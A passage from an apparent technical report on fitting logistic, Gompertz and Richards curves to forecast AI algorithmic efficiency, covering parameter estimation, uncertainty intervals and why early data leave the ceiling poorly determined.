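Efficiency series rarely have such a stretch, and researchers usually set their first value to 1. That value is a definition, so there is no point in estimating it. The forecaster can instead fix it in one of two ways, which have different meanings.

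There are two ways to fit a logistic curve to efficiency measured relative to a reference year. One is to set the baseline to 1, or to 0 on the logarithmic scale. The curve then flattens towards 1 as it goes back in time, which implies that there was hardly any progress before the series began. The other is to make the curve pass through 1 in the reference year, with lower values before that. Tjørve and Tjørve describe a version of the Gompertz curve, another S-curve, that does this by using the starting value as a parameter in place of the inflection date. Epoch AI's forecasting tool similarly uses an efficiency curve that is almost exactly 1 in 2022 and has no floor at that level.

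In the worked example, raising the baseline from 0 to 1 hardly affects the later years, and efficiency in 2030 is 500.5 instead of 500. But in 2024 it is 2.4 instead of 1.4, and the yearly multiple is 1.9 instead of 3.0. A fit to the logarithm of efficiency would be sensitive to that difference.

The baseline can also change the forecast directly, because a logistic's inflection point is exactly halfway between its baseline and its ceiling. If a logistic fitted to the logarithm of efficiency has its inflection point at 2 orders of magnitude, its ceiling is 4 with a baseline of 0 and 5 with a baseline of −1, so lowering the baseline by a factor of ten raises the ceiling by a factor of ten.

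If AlexNet was itself a large advance, as Hernandez and Brown thought, efficiency before 2012 was well below 1. A baseline of 1 would then be wrong for the AlexNet series, and the right one can't be estimated from its six points because they all come after the advance. It would be better to try several fixed baselines and report how much the ceiling changes.

Forcing the curve through the first point also has a drawback, because that point is itself a measurement. If AlexNet's training had ended earlier, after 62 passes, every later value in the series would have been about 30% lower. A fit that treats the first point as exact puts all of this error into the rest of the curve. It is safer to fix the baseline but let the curve miss the first point slightly, as it does the others.

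### Gompertz and Richards curves

In a logistic curve, the slowdown is a mirror image of the take-off. *PMAnalyzer* and other work that uses the curve assume this symmetry because it is part of the formula, but real growth can be asymmetrical. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, distinguishes symmetric S-curves such as the logistic from asymmetric ones and from flexible ones whose inflection point can move.

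The best-known asymmetric curve is the Gompertz curve, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz devised in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age. With a baseline of zero, its formula is:

E(t) = A × exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

The Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point at A/e, or 36.8% of its ceiling A, so most of the rise comes after the growth rate has peaked. In *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, Winsor (1932) recommended it for growth that reaches its inflection point when roughly 35 to 40% of the total is complete. He saw no reason to expect it to fit a wider range of data than other three-parameter S-curves.

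The Gompertz curve's proportional growth rate is k × ln(A/E), so the remaining distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude, shrinks by the same percentage every year. Algorithms could improve this way. If there is a fixed stock of ideas, each idea cuts computation by the same percentage, and researchers find a quarter of the remaining ideas every year, efficiency follows a Gompertz curve rather than a logistic one. With three orders of magnitude left, it grows 5.6-fold in the first year, 3.7-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third.

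The same growth law causes problems at the lower end, because the growth rate has no upper limit as efficiency approaches zero. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* encountered this problem with tumour growth. The experiments showed no such rapid early growth, so the paper used a modified curve that grows exponentially until it reaches 36.8% of the ceiling. A Gompertz curve in the efficiency multiplier could likewise fit recent years well but imply implausibly fast progress a few years earlier.

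The curve in Epoch AI's tool has the opposite asymmetry. The tool takes an exponential trend v and caps it at a ceiling l with the formula l × (1 − exp(−v/l)). This gives an S-curve in the multiplier, but not a logistic. Growth peaks when v equals l, at 63.2% of the ceiling, and then falls off sharply. With the same early growth and ceiling as in the worked example, this curve reaches 99.99% of the ceiling by 2032, compared with 90% for the logistic.

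The Richards curve covers all these cases approximately by adding a parameter, ν, to the logistic growth law:

(dE/dt) / E = k(1 − (E/A)^ν)

When ν is 1, this curve is the logistic. As ν approaches 0, with k increased to compensate, it becomes the Gompertz curve. *Comprehensive and deep learning classification for analyses of the biological complexity*, a study of bacterial growth, gives a version with a baseline, in which growth is fastest at a fraction (1/(1 + ν))^(1/ν) of the way from baseline to ceiling. This fraction is 50% when ν is 1 and 63% when ν is 3. The added flexibility requires the forecaster to estimate the shape of the slowdown as well as its level and date.

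The next table shows what the assumption of symmetry does to a forecast. In the middle column, the forecaster knows that growth in the multiplier peaked at an efficiency of 500. In the last column, the forecaster knows that growth in the logarithm peaked at 2 orders of magnitude, or an efficiency of 100. The baselines are 0 on each scale. (Epoch AI applies its formula only to the multiplier, so its entry in the last column is hypothetical.)

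| Curve | Inflection point, share of the rise | Ceiling if the multiplier turns at 500 | Ceiling if the logarithm turns at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 36.8% | 1,359 | about 270,000 |
| Logistic | 50% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Epoch AI's formula | 63.2% | 791 | about 1,460 |

The highest ceiling is less than twice the lowest on the multiplier scale, but almost 190 times the lowest on the logarithmic scale, where forecasters have better reasons to fit an S-curve. Even a forecaster who knew the exact inflection point would need to know the shape of the curve to get the ceiling right.

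Rate parameters don't carry over from one curve to another either. *Predictive Mathematical Models of the Short-Term and Long-Term Growth*, a paper on COVID-19 cases, notes that a logistic with ceiling A and rate k has a peak growth rate of kA/4, while a Gompertz curve with the same values has a peak of kA/e. With the values from the worked example, the peak is 275 units a year for the logistic and 405 for the Gompertz. The paper adds that the Gompertz parameters are harder to determine in practice.

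Data can sometimes show which shape is right. Franses (1994), in *A method to select between Gompertz and logistic trend curves*, proposed a test that uses the logarithm of the growth rate. This falls in a straight line over time for a Gompertz curve, but for a logistic it stays almost level at first and then bends downwards. Franses regressed it on time and time squared and checked whether the squared term was statistically significant. In the working-paper version, *The Gompertz Curve*, he found a clear bend for the number of tractors in Spain, which favours the logistic, and none for the number of cars in the Netherlands between 1965 and 1989, which favours the Gompertz. He warned that the wrong choice can have a large effect on a forecast, because the Gompertz curve approaches its ceiling more slowly.

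The AlexNet series has only six values, at irregular intervals, compared with 25 yearly values in the Dutch series. Small errors in the levels also become large errors in the growth rates, so a forecaster would learn very little about AI efficiency from the test at present.

Even much denser data may not settle whether a symmetric or an asymmetric curve fits better. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, tracked how AI agents' scores improved as they worked on 134 tasks, usually for 12 hours at a time. It fitted four three-parameter S-curves to the average scores. The logistic in the logarithm of elapsed time had the smallest typical error, at 0.390 points on a scale of 0 to 100. A Gompertz curve on the same time scale had an error of 0.402, and the worst of the four had 0.404. A straight line had an error of 0.717. These are scores within a single run rather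 than gains in algorithmic efficiency, but they show that symmetric and asymmetric curves can fit almost equally well even when growth is clearly levelling off.

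## Estimating the parameters by nonlinear regression

After choosing a formula, a forecaster has to find the parameter values that bring the curve closest to the data. The usual criterion is least squares. The gap between a measured value yᵢ and the curve's value at the same date is the residual, and the forecaster looks for the parameters that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible:

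S = Σ (yᵢ − E(tᵢ))²

Calculus gives a single formula for the best parameters of a straight line, but it does this for only two of a logistic curve's four parameters. The curve is B + (A − B)s, where s = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))). If k and t0 were known, a forecaster could calculate s for every date and run an ordinary straight-line regression of y on s, with B as the intercept and A − B as the slope. But k and t0 are inside the exponential, and the equations for them add up a different exponential for each date. These equations can't be solved by algebra, so a computer has to start from a guess and improve it in steps, a method called nonlinear least squares.

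### One step of the fit

Each step uses the curve's derivatives, which give the change in its height when one parameter changes slightly:

- baseline: ∂E/∂B = 1 − s
- ceiling: ∂E/∂A = s
- rate: ∂E/∂k = (A − B) × (t − t0) × s(1 − s)
- inflection date: ∂E/∂t0 = −(A − B) × k × s(1 − s)

The baseline mainly affects the early part of the curve, and the ceiling mainly affects the late part. Moving t0 changes the curve most at the inflection point. Changing k has no effect there but moves the curve in opposite directions on either side.

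Suppose a series of efficiency values, in orders of magnitude, runs 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1.3, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.8 at two-year intervals from 2012 to 2024. A forecaster can choose starting values from a plot. The early points flatten out near 0, which gives the baseline, and the latest ones approach about 3, which gives the ceiling. The inflection date is when the data cross the halfway level of 1.5, roughly 2018. The rate k comes from the steepest slope, which for a logistic is k(A − B)/4. The points rise by 0.7 between 2018 and 2020, or 0.35 a year, so k is about 4 × 0.35 ÷ 3, or roughly 0.5.

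The table gives the residuals and derivatives at these starting values.

| Year | Measured | Curve | Residual | ∂E/∂B | ∂E/∂A | ∂E/∂k | ∂E/∂t0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.1 | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.81 | −0.07 |
| 2014 | 0.3 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −1.26 | −0.16 |
| 2016 | 0.7 | 0.81 | −0.11 | 0.73 | 0.27 | −1.18 | −0.29 |
| 2018 | 1.3 | 1.50 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.38 |
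| 2020 | 2.0 | 2.19 | −0.19 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.18 | −0.29 |
| 2022 | 2.5 | 2.64 | −0.14 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.26 | −0.16 |
| 2024 | 2.8 | 2.86 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.81 | −0.07 |

The curve is too high everywhere, most of all near the middle, which is the pattern that a later inflection date would correct. The Gauss–Newton method finds the correction by treating the curve as if it changed in proportion to each parameter. The best changes then come from an ordinary linear regression of the residuals on the four derivative columns:

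(JᵀJ) δ = Jᵀr

J is the matrix of derivatives, r the vector of residuals and δ the vector of changes to the parameters. In the example, one step moves the inflection date to 2018.46, the rate to 0.45, the ceiling to 3.02 and the baseline to −0.06, reducing the sum of squares from 0.117 to 0.0015. The derivatives are different at the new values, so the computer recalculates them and repeats the step. This moves the inflection date to 2018.53 and the ceiling to 3.04, and reduces the sum to 0.0003.

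From a worse starting point, the proportional approximation can be so poor that a full step makes the fit worse. The Levenberg–Marquardt method prevents this by adding a damping term λ to the diagonal of the matrix:

(JᵀJ + λI) δ = Jᵀr

When λ is close to zero, this is the Gauss–Newton step. A large λ gives a short step in the direction in which the sum of squares falls fastest. With λ at 1, the first step above would have moved the inflection date by 0.07 years instead of 0.46. A typical program lowers λ after every step that improves the fit. If a step makes the fit worse, the program discards it, raises λ and tries again. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) derives the same formula by minimising the linear approximation with a limit on the step's length.

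Damping matters most when two parameters affect the curve in nearly the same way, because large opposite changes in them then hardly alter the fit. *Improvements to the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm for nonlinear least-squares minimization* (2012) describes the resulting error surface as narrow, winding canyons surrounded by plateaus. On a plateau, parameters can drift to extreme values, which physicists call "parameter evaporation". In a logistic fit, the ceiling is the parameter most likely to drift.

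### When to stop, and where to start

The program stops when a step changes the sum of squares or the parameters by less than a small tolerance. If the tolerance is too loose, it can stop long before it reaches the best fit. This happened in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which fitted a scaling law to decide how to divide computation between model size and training data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that the original program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. The smaller numbers triggered the stopping rule early, both in the main fit and in the repeated fits behind the study's error estimates. The parameters in those repeated fits barely moved from their starting values, which made the error estimates far too narrow. The study's range for one exponent was 0.454 to 0.455, and the replication's was about 50 times wider.

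A fitting program can also reach its limit on evaluations of the curve before it settles on an answer. The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* generated noisy points from a known logistic and fitted a curve to them with SciPy, a standard scientific software library. When the points ended at the inflection point, the program stopped without an answer after 800 evaluations. The post warns against adjusting the settings just to make the error message disappear, since the data may be insufficient to determine the parameters.

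A fit that converges may have reached only a local minimum. The usual remedy is to start from many points and keep the best result, but this doesn't guarantee finding the global minimum. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested the standard procedure for fitting scaling laws on four published datasets, using a method that calculates the lowest possible error. Even with 3,125 starting points, the procedure ended with errors 2% to 180% above that minimum. On one dataset, a coarser set of 32 starting points gave a lower error.

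A logistic is easier because only two of its parameters, k and t0, need a search. The forecaster can try a few hundred combinations of them, find B and A for each by straight-line regression, and start the fit from the best one. *The geometry of nonlinear least squares* (2010) discusses this separation under the name variable projection.

### Raw multipliers or logarithms

Least squares gives equal weight to residuals of the same size, wherever they occur. Whether that is appropriate depends on the error model, the forecaster's assumption about how large the measurement errors are. Suppose three efficiency measurements are 2, 20 and 200. Curve P is wrong by a factor of two on the first two values but matches the third, while curve Q matches the first two but is 15% too high on the third.

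| | Measured | Curve P | Curve Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early value | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle value | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Latest value | 200 | 200 | 230 |
| Sum of squares, raw multipliers | | 404 | 900 |
| Sum of squares, base-10 logarithms | | 0.181 | 0.004 |

P fits the raw multipliers better, because Q's error of 30 units at the end counts for more than P's two errors of a factor of two each. On logarithms, Q fits better by a factor of almost 50. The latest few values therefore dominate a fit to raw multipliers, whereas a fit to logarithms gives a 15% error the same weight at every level.

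Some values are also more reliable than others. The forecaster can allow for this by dividing each residual by its standard error before squaring it, which turns the sum of squares into a chi-square function. If the standard error is 0.1 orders of magnitude for a retrained network and 0.3 for one whose computation is only estimated, the retrained network gets nine times the weight. Modis (2007), who by his own count had fitted more than 15,000 logistic curves, recommends this method in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* but concedes that the standard errors are usually rough guesses. When he returned after ten years to his data on AIDS cases in the United States, he found that some of the published figures had changed by up to 80%.

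### Problems with efficiency data

Least squares with equal weights works best with plenty of data and with errors that are independent and average zero. Efficiency series meet none of these conditions. The AlexNet series has six values, so fitting a four-parameter curve leaves only two degrees of freedom for detecting a bad fit, or three if the baseline is fixed.

Because a series of records can only rise, overestimates of efficiency distort it more than underestimates. If efficiency triples every year and analysts underestimate one model's computation by a factor of three, that model appears a year ahead of the trend, and the series stays flat for about a year until another model beats it. A flat stretch near the end of the series can produce a false ceiling in a logistic fit. It would be safer to fit all comparable models and describe the frontier statistically, or at least to repeat the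 fit without the latest record.

Measurements in a series also often share errors. The values in a joined-benchmark series all depend on the same estimated slope, and those in a retraining series are all relative to the same first network. Shared errors don't cancel out as the series gets longer. If the errors in ten measurements have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average is only as accurate as that of about 1.8 independent measurements. Errors that drift over time are worse, since a gradual change in how analysts estimate computation can look like a change in the pace of progress.

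If a figure for training computation is wrong by a factor of two, the efficiency estimate will also be wrong by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. To limit the effect of large errors, some researchers use the Huber loss, which squares small residuals but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) applies it to the logarithms of its data. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) removes outliers before fitting S-curves to training runs. Both methods make sense with dozens of points, but in a series of six, an apparent outlier may be the first sign of a real slowdown or the only evidence against one.

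### Bounds

Most fitting programs let the forecaster restrict each parameter to a range. Some limits follow from the parameter's meaning. The rate must be positive for a rising curve, and the multiplier's baseline can't be negative. Limits on the ceiling are harder to justify, because nobody knows the maximum possible efficiency.

When an estimate stops exactly at a bound, the error would usually fall further if the parameter could go beyond it, and the reported value then comes from the forecaster's choice of range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, for example, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises problems and is rewarded for correct answers, and fitted S-curves to its test scores as computation increased. They limited the ceiling to 1, since a model can't solve more than 100% of the problems. For two of the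 ten combinations of training data and test, the estimated ceiling stopped at 1.000. For one of these, a coding test, a fit against training steps instead of computation put the midpoint at about 20,000 steps, although the data ended at step 200. Cheng and colleagues describe this midpoint as weakly identified, and the estimated ceiling of 100% is no more reliable.

The upper bound on the ceiling is at least a real limit for a test score, but for efficiency it would be an assumption. The forecaster can check this assumption by raising the bound and fitting the curve again. If the estimated ceiling is 1,000 with a bound of 1,000, and 10,000 with a bound of 10,000, the data do not determine the ceiling. It would then be more accurate to report that the regression did not identify a ceiling within the range.

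### Uncertainty intervals

Standard software calculates each parameter's margin of error from J, the matrix of the curve's derivatives with respect to its parameters at the best fit. If each measurement has an error with standard deviation σ, σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹ gives the parameters' variances and covariances. The estimate plus or minus two standard errors is roughly a 95% interval, which is always symmetric. The formula is exact only if the curve is linear in its parameters, so the interval for the ceiling of a logistic can be badly wrong.

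Fitting the example series without its last value, as if the year were 2022, shows the problem. The fit has a baseline fixed at 0 and an assumed error of 0.1 orders of magnitude, or about 26%, in each measurement. The best-fitting ceiling is 2.94 orders of magnitude, or about 870-fold. The local approximation gives an interval from about 220-fold to 3,500-fold, and the lower end is below the 316-fold gain already measured in 2022.

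The profile likelihood avoids the approximation. The forecaster fixes the ceiling at a series of values, refits the other parameters each time, and records how much worse the fit becomes.

| Ceiling held at | Sum of squares after refitting | Sum predicted by the local approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.067 | 0.032 |
| 400 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| 870 (best fit) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.041 | 0.119 |

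With normally distributed errors, the 95% interval contains every ceiling for which the sum of squares is within 3.84σ² (here 0.038) of its minimum. It runs from roughly 300 to 9,000. A ceiling that is too low fits the latest measurements poorly, but a later inflection date and a slower rate can offset most of the error from a ceiling that is too high. The local approximation does not capture this asymmetry and makes high ceilings look much less plausible than they are.

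A third method, the bootstrap, repeats the fit on many resampled datasets. The forecaster creates each one by drawing points at random from the original data, with replacement, until it is the same size as the original. After a few hundred refits, the middle 95% of the estimated ceilings gives the interval. *Practical Scaling Laws* used 200 such datasets and restarted the fit from eight random points on each. The restarts reduce the risk of mistaking a failed search for real variation between datasets.

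The bootstrap allows asymmetric intervals but works poorly on short series. With six points, about a third of the artificial datasets leave out the latest one, which is often the only one that is very informative about the ceiling. In some of these refits the estimated ceiling will reach its bound, so the top of the interval may again reflect the forecaster's choice of bound. Drawing points one by one also ignores errors that they share. For efficiency data, the profile likelihood is probably the best default because it shows directly which ceilings the data can exclude, though it also needs a realistic estimate of the size of the errors.

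Modis gives a more reassuring estimate, based on 40,000 simulated fits he ran with Alain Debecker. If data with errors of about 10% cover half of the S-curve, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20% at 95% confidence. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* got no answer from data covering the same half, partly because its errors were a fixed 5% of the ceiling, far more than 10% of most early values. The simulations also assume that growth is logistic. Modis warns that fits tend to put the ceiling too low, so he tries several weightings and keeps the highest result. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

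All these intervals assume that the formula is correct, and even then they can be very wide. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two scaling-law fits whose errors were within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest scale in the data, the fits differed by a factor of 75 in the computation needed to reach the same performance.

### Why a high R-squared does not validate a forecast

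Forecasters often report R-squared, which is 1 minus the sum of squared residuals divided by the sum of squared deviations of the data from their average. A value near 1 means that the curve is much closer to the data than a flat line would be. A high value is very easy to get when the series rises steadily. A straight line, which has no ceiling, has an R-squared of 0.98 on the seven-point example, even though the points form an S. On the six points up to 2022, a curve with a ceiling of 400 has an R-squared of 0.996, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 has an R-squared of 0.991.

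Cheng and colleagues found the same with real data. They compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of computation, which never levels off. The R-squared values of the two fits differed by less than 0.04 in every case when they measured computation in processor time, and by at most about 0.07 when they counted training steps. For one model's coding scores, changing the horizontal axis from processor time to training steps lowered the fitted ceiling from 49% to 38% and raised the R-squared from 0.87 to 0.96.

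Both training runs then continued to nearly twice the computation used for the fits. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line and showed no sign of a plateau. The model trained on mathematics and code levelled off on most tests, as the S-curve had predicted. A forecaster could not have told from the R-squared values for the first part of training which model would level off.

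A fitted curve is best tested on data that the fit has not used. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* judged its S-curve for time horizons by in-sample error, citing the small number of models. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* fitted its curves to the first 71% of each run on average and validated them on the rest. An efficiency series can be tested in a similar way, by fitting the curve to data up to an earlier year and comparing its forecast with later data.

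### ScaleRL: a favourable case

The most convincing S-curve forecast in this area comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which developed a reinforcement-learning recipe called ScaleRL. Its formula for the share of problems solved, R, after an amount of computation C is:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation at the midpoint and B is the steepness. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of computation, C, because (C_mid/C)^B equals exp(−B(ln C − ln C_mid)).

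The researchers set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. They measured computation in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) and left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and don't yet follow the curve. Because A, B and C_mid were difficult to fit together, they tried every ceiling A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005 with each of 100 values of C_mid, fitted only B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

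For the main test, they fitted the curve to a run's scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then let the run continue to 100,000. The later scores followed the forecast closely. The fitted ceiling was 0.645. It stayed the same when they started the fit at 0 or 5,000 GPU-hours, and rose only to 0.655 when they included the whole run. A power law fitted to the first half of the run gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 with the later start.

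They also repeated a smaller version of the training three times to measure how much the results varied by chance. The ceiling differed by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they adopted an error margin of 0.02. The repeated runs are better evidence than a calculated interval because they include the randomness of training.

The forecast was easier than the doubling of computation suggests, because the data used for the fit already included the bend in the curve. With a fitted midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70, those data ran from 3% to 93% of the way up the curve, and the second 50,000 GPU-hours went only from 93% to 98%. A second test, on a larger model, went from about 90% to 98%. The results confirmed that the curve would keep flattening as expected. The method loses its advantage when most runs stop earlier. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*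 (2026) considered the same formula but used a straight line in the logarithm of computation, because most of its runs were too short to identify a ceiling reliably.

A fit of efficiency over calendar years lacks almost all the conditions that made the ScaleRL fit work. The ScaleRL researchers chose how much computation to use, measured every point in the same way, and could repeat the run. The history of AI can't be repeated. Efficiency also has no known maximum, unlike the ScaleRL score, which could not exceed 100%.

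The most important difference is that each ScaleRL curve describes a single recipe, and changing the recipe changed the ceiling. In an earlier version, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, an increase several times the error margin. Among the large runs, ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.71, depending on the size of the model and the training settings. Algorithmic progress consists of changes like these, so even a curve that accurately predicts where one recipe will level off can't predict how good the next one will be.

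## Why early data do not fix the ceiling

The ScaleRL forecast relied on data that already included the bend in the curve. Before the bend, a logistic is almost the same as an exponential, and when the baseline is zero the formula shows exactly how close they are. With x standing for exp(k(t − t0)), the logistic E and the exponential X that it follows at first are:

E = A × x / (1 + x)

X = A × x

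The logistic's shortfall, as a fraction of the exponential, is:

(X − E) / X = 1 − 1 / (1 + x) = x / (1 + x) = E / A

The logistic's shortfall from the exponential therefore equals the fraction of the ceiling that efficiency has reached, so at 5% of the ceiling the shortfall is 5%. Even a 26% error would be small for an efficiency estimate. If analysts overestimate a training run's computation by a factor of two, their efficiency estimate is 50% too low, and the logistic does not fall that far below the exponential until the inflection point.

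In practice the bend is even harder to see, because the forecaster has to estimate the early exponential from the same data. Suppose efficiency triples every year at first, and the forecaster has six yearly measurements, the last of them at 5% of the ceiling. The best-fitting exponential grows by a factor of 2.98 a year instead of 3.00. This slightly lower rate accounts for most of the bend, leaving a gap of at most 1.6% between the exponential and any measurement.

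The table repeats this calculation for later stages of the curve. Its last column gives the number of measurements the forecaster would need at each date for the bend to reach twice its standard error, if the errors are independent and 26% each.

| Latest value, as a share of the ceiling | Largest gap to the best-fitting exponential | Measurements needed per date |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | about 350 |
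| 10% | 3.3% | 84 |
| 25% | 8.4% | 12 |
| 50% | 18% | 3 |
| 75% | 28% | 1 |

Even that many measurements would only establish that growth is slowing. In early data, the size of the bend is roughly proportional to 1/A, where A is the ceiling. If the margin of error is as large as the bend, 1/A could be anything from zero to twice its estimate, so the ceiling could be anything from half its estimate to infinity.

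### Trading the ceiling against the inflection date

Long before the inflection point, the logistic is approximately:

E ≈ A × exp(−k × t0) × exp(k × t)

Early data determine the rate k and the product A × exp(−k × t0), but they don't determine the ceiling A and the inflection point t0 separately. Raising the ceiling tenfold leaves the early curve almost unchanged if the inflection point also moves later by ln(10) ÷ k, or about 2.1 years when k is 1.1. In the worked example, which has a ceiling of 1,000 and an inflection point in 2030, efficiency is 12.1 in 2026. With a ceiling of 10,000 and an inflection point in early 2032, it is 12.3. By 2034, efficiency is 988 on the first curve and about 8,900 on the second.

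The derivatives used in the regression show the same problem. With a baseline of zero, the derivative for the inflection date is the derivative for the ceiling multiplied by −Ak(1 − s). As s rises from 0.1% to 5%, that multiplier changes by only about 5%. The two derivatives are therefore nearly proportional, and the regression can barely separate the effects of the two parameters. An unknown baseline adds a third parameter that can offset changes in the other two.

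A parameter is identifiable in principle if different values of it would produce different data, and identifiable in practice if the difference is large enough to detect despite the noise. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* uses the same approximation to show that early data can't identify a tumour's maximum size. With 22 simulated measurements from the first five days of growth, only the growth rate was identifiable. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fitted a logistic to measurements from the early and middle parts of the curve. The ceiling was still identifiable in principle, but its confidence region was extremely wide.

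Fitting a logistic to the logarithm of efficiency doesn't remove the difficulty, because the same algebra applies to the number of orders of magnitude gained. The middle of such a curve is also hard to distinguish from exponential growth. If the curve spans three orders of magnitude and peaks at a tripling per year, it stays within 30% of a constant yearly tripling for two years on either side of its inflection point. Four years of apparently steady growth could therefore come from an exponential, the early part of a logistic in the multiplier, or the middle of a logistic in the logarithm.

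### A ceiling from three measurements

With a baseline of zero, a forecaster can calculate the other three parameters from just three measurements, which makes the effect of a small error easy to see. The reciprocal of the logistic is:

1/E = 1/A + (1/A) × exp(−k(t − t0))

The second term shrinks by the same factor in every interval of equal length. For three equally spaced values y0, y1 and y2, this means that:

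(1/y1 − 1/A)² = (1/y0 − 1/A) × (1/y2 − 1/A)

Solving for A gives:

A = (2 × y0 × y1 × y2 − y1² × (y0 + y2)) / (y0 × y2 − y1²)

If the values are 1, 6 and 30, the numerator is 360 − 1,116 = −756 and the denominator is 30 − 36 = −6, so the ceiling is 126. The next table changes only the middle value.

| Middle value | Growth in the two intervals | Ceiling | Forecast one interval later |
|---|---|---|---|
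| 6.6 | 6.6×, then 4.5× | 70 | 59 |
| 6.0 | 6.0×, then 5.0× | 126 | 83 |
| 5.6 | 5.6×, then 5.4× | 468 | 131 |
| 5.4 | 5.4×, then 5.6× | none | none |

The denominator reaches zero when the middle value is the square root of 30, or about 5.48, because the three points then lie on an exponential. Below that value, the growth factor rises from one interval to the next, which can't happen in a logistic with a baseline of zero, so no finite positive ceiling fits the points. An error of less than 9% in the middle value can therefore change the estimate from a ceiling of 126 to no finite ceiling, even though the last value is almost a quarter of 126.

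The AlexNet series is just as unstable. If MobileNet v1 represents 2017, the efficiency values for 2017, 2018 and 2019 are 11, 25 and 44, and the formula puts the ceiling at 72. If ShuffleNet v1 represents 2017, the first value is 21. Growth then speeds up, and no rising logistic with a baseline of zero passes through the three points. (Both calculations treat the networks as exactly one year apart.)

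### When the slowdown has a different cause

All of these calculations assume that growth is exactly logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, argue that this assumption can make the ceiling look easier to estimate than it is. They describe S-curves in general with the growth law:

dE/dt = k × H(E) × E

The damping term H starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic, H = 1 − E/A. Because early data are collected while H is close to 1, they are informative about k but contain very little information about how H will fall later.

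In one example, H stays at 1 until the curve reaches half its ceiling, so growth is purely exponential up to that level. H then falls in a straight line to 0. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical below 0.25, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from that range couldn't distinguish them. Other curves in the paper match up to the inflection point but then level off at different heights.

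A simulated epidemic shows how this could happen. Sandberg and colleagues divided a population into groups of 10% and 90%. In one version, 80% of the larger group was immune. In the other, nobody in the larger group was immune, but infected people took ten days to become infectious. Total cases were nearly the same in both versions for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. Algorithmic progress could have a similar structure. If early gains come mainly from correcting obvious inefficiencies and later ones require new network designs, a forecaster can infer very little about the supply of new designs from the pace of the corrections. Fitting a logistic would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but with what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

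They also tested the easier case in which growth is logistic. The true curve had a ceiling of 1, a rate of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. They took five measurements at times −5 to −1, with a typical error of 0.05, and estimated the parameters by Bayesian updating, which starts from a range of plausible values and reweights them by how well they fit the data. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the correct rate in advance, it averaged 1.04 with a standard deviation of 0.19.

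Sandberg and colleagues present this as evidence that knowing the underlying process helps, since the average estimate was much closer to 1, but the individual estimates also varied more. Bias and spread together give a typical error of about 0.18 without the rate and 0.19 with it, so someone making a single forecast would have gained nothing from the rate. The starting assumptions were also favourable because they gave equal probability to all ceilings from 0 to 2, which made the average correct before any data were included. Without such a limit on the ceiling, the estimates would probably have been much worse.

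Fits to early data also tend to place the inflection point close to the present. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic as new cases arrived, and the estimated inflection date kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real inflection at around day 20. They see a similar pattern in predictions of peak oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has continued to rise. Forecasts that AI progress is just now passing its inflection point therefore deserve some suspicion.

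Their simplest remedy is to stop forecasting from fitted S-curves. They accept that decision-makers can't always wait for better evidence, and recommend that anyone who must forecast learn as much as possible about the process behind the curve. If there is good reason to think that the slowdown mirrors the take-off, data up to the inflection point also determine the second half. Independent evidence about the ceiling helps too. In an epidemic, for example, the number of infected people can't exceed the population. But they distrust a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once the data pass a third of the ceiling, because the COVID-19 paper that proposed it greatly underestimated the ceilings. For algorithmic efficiency, nobody has shown that progress is symmetrical, and any ceiling supplied from outside the data is itself an assumption.

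### How much of the curve is enough

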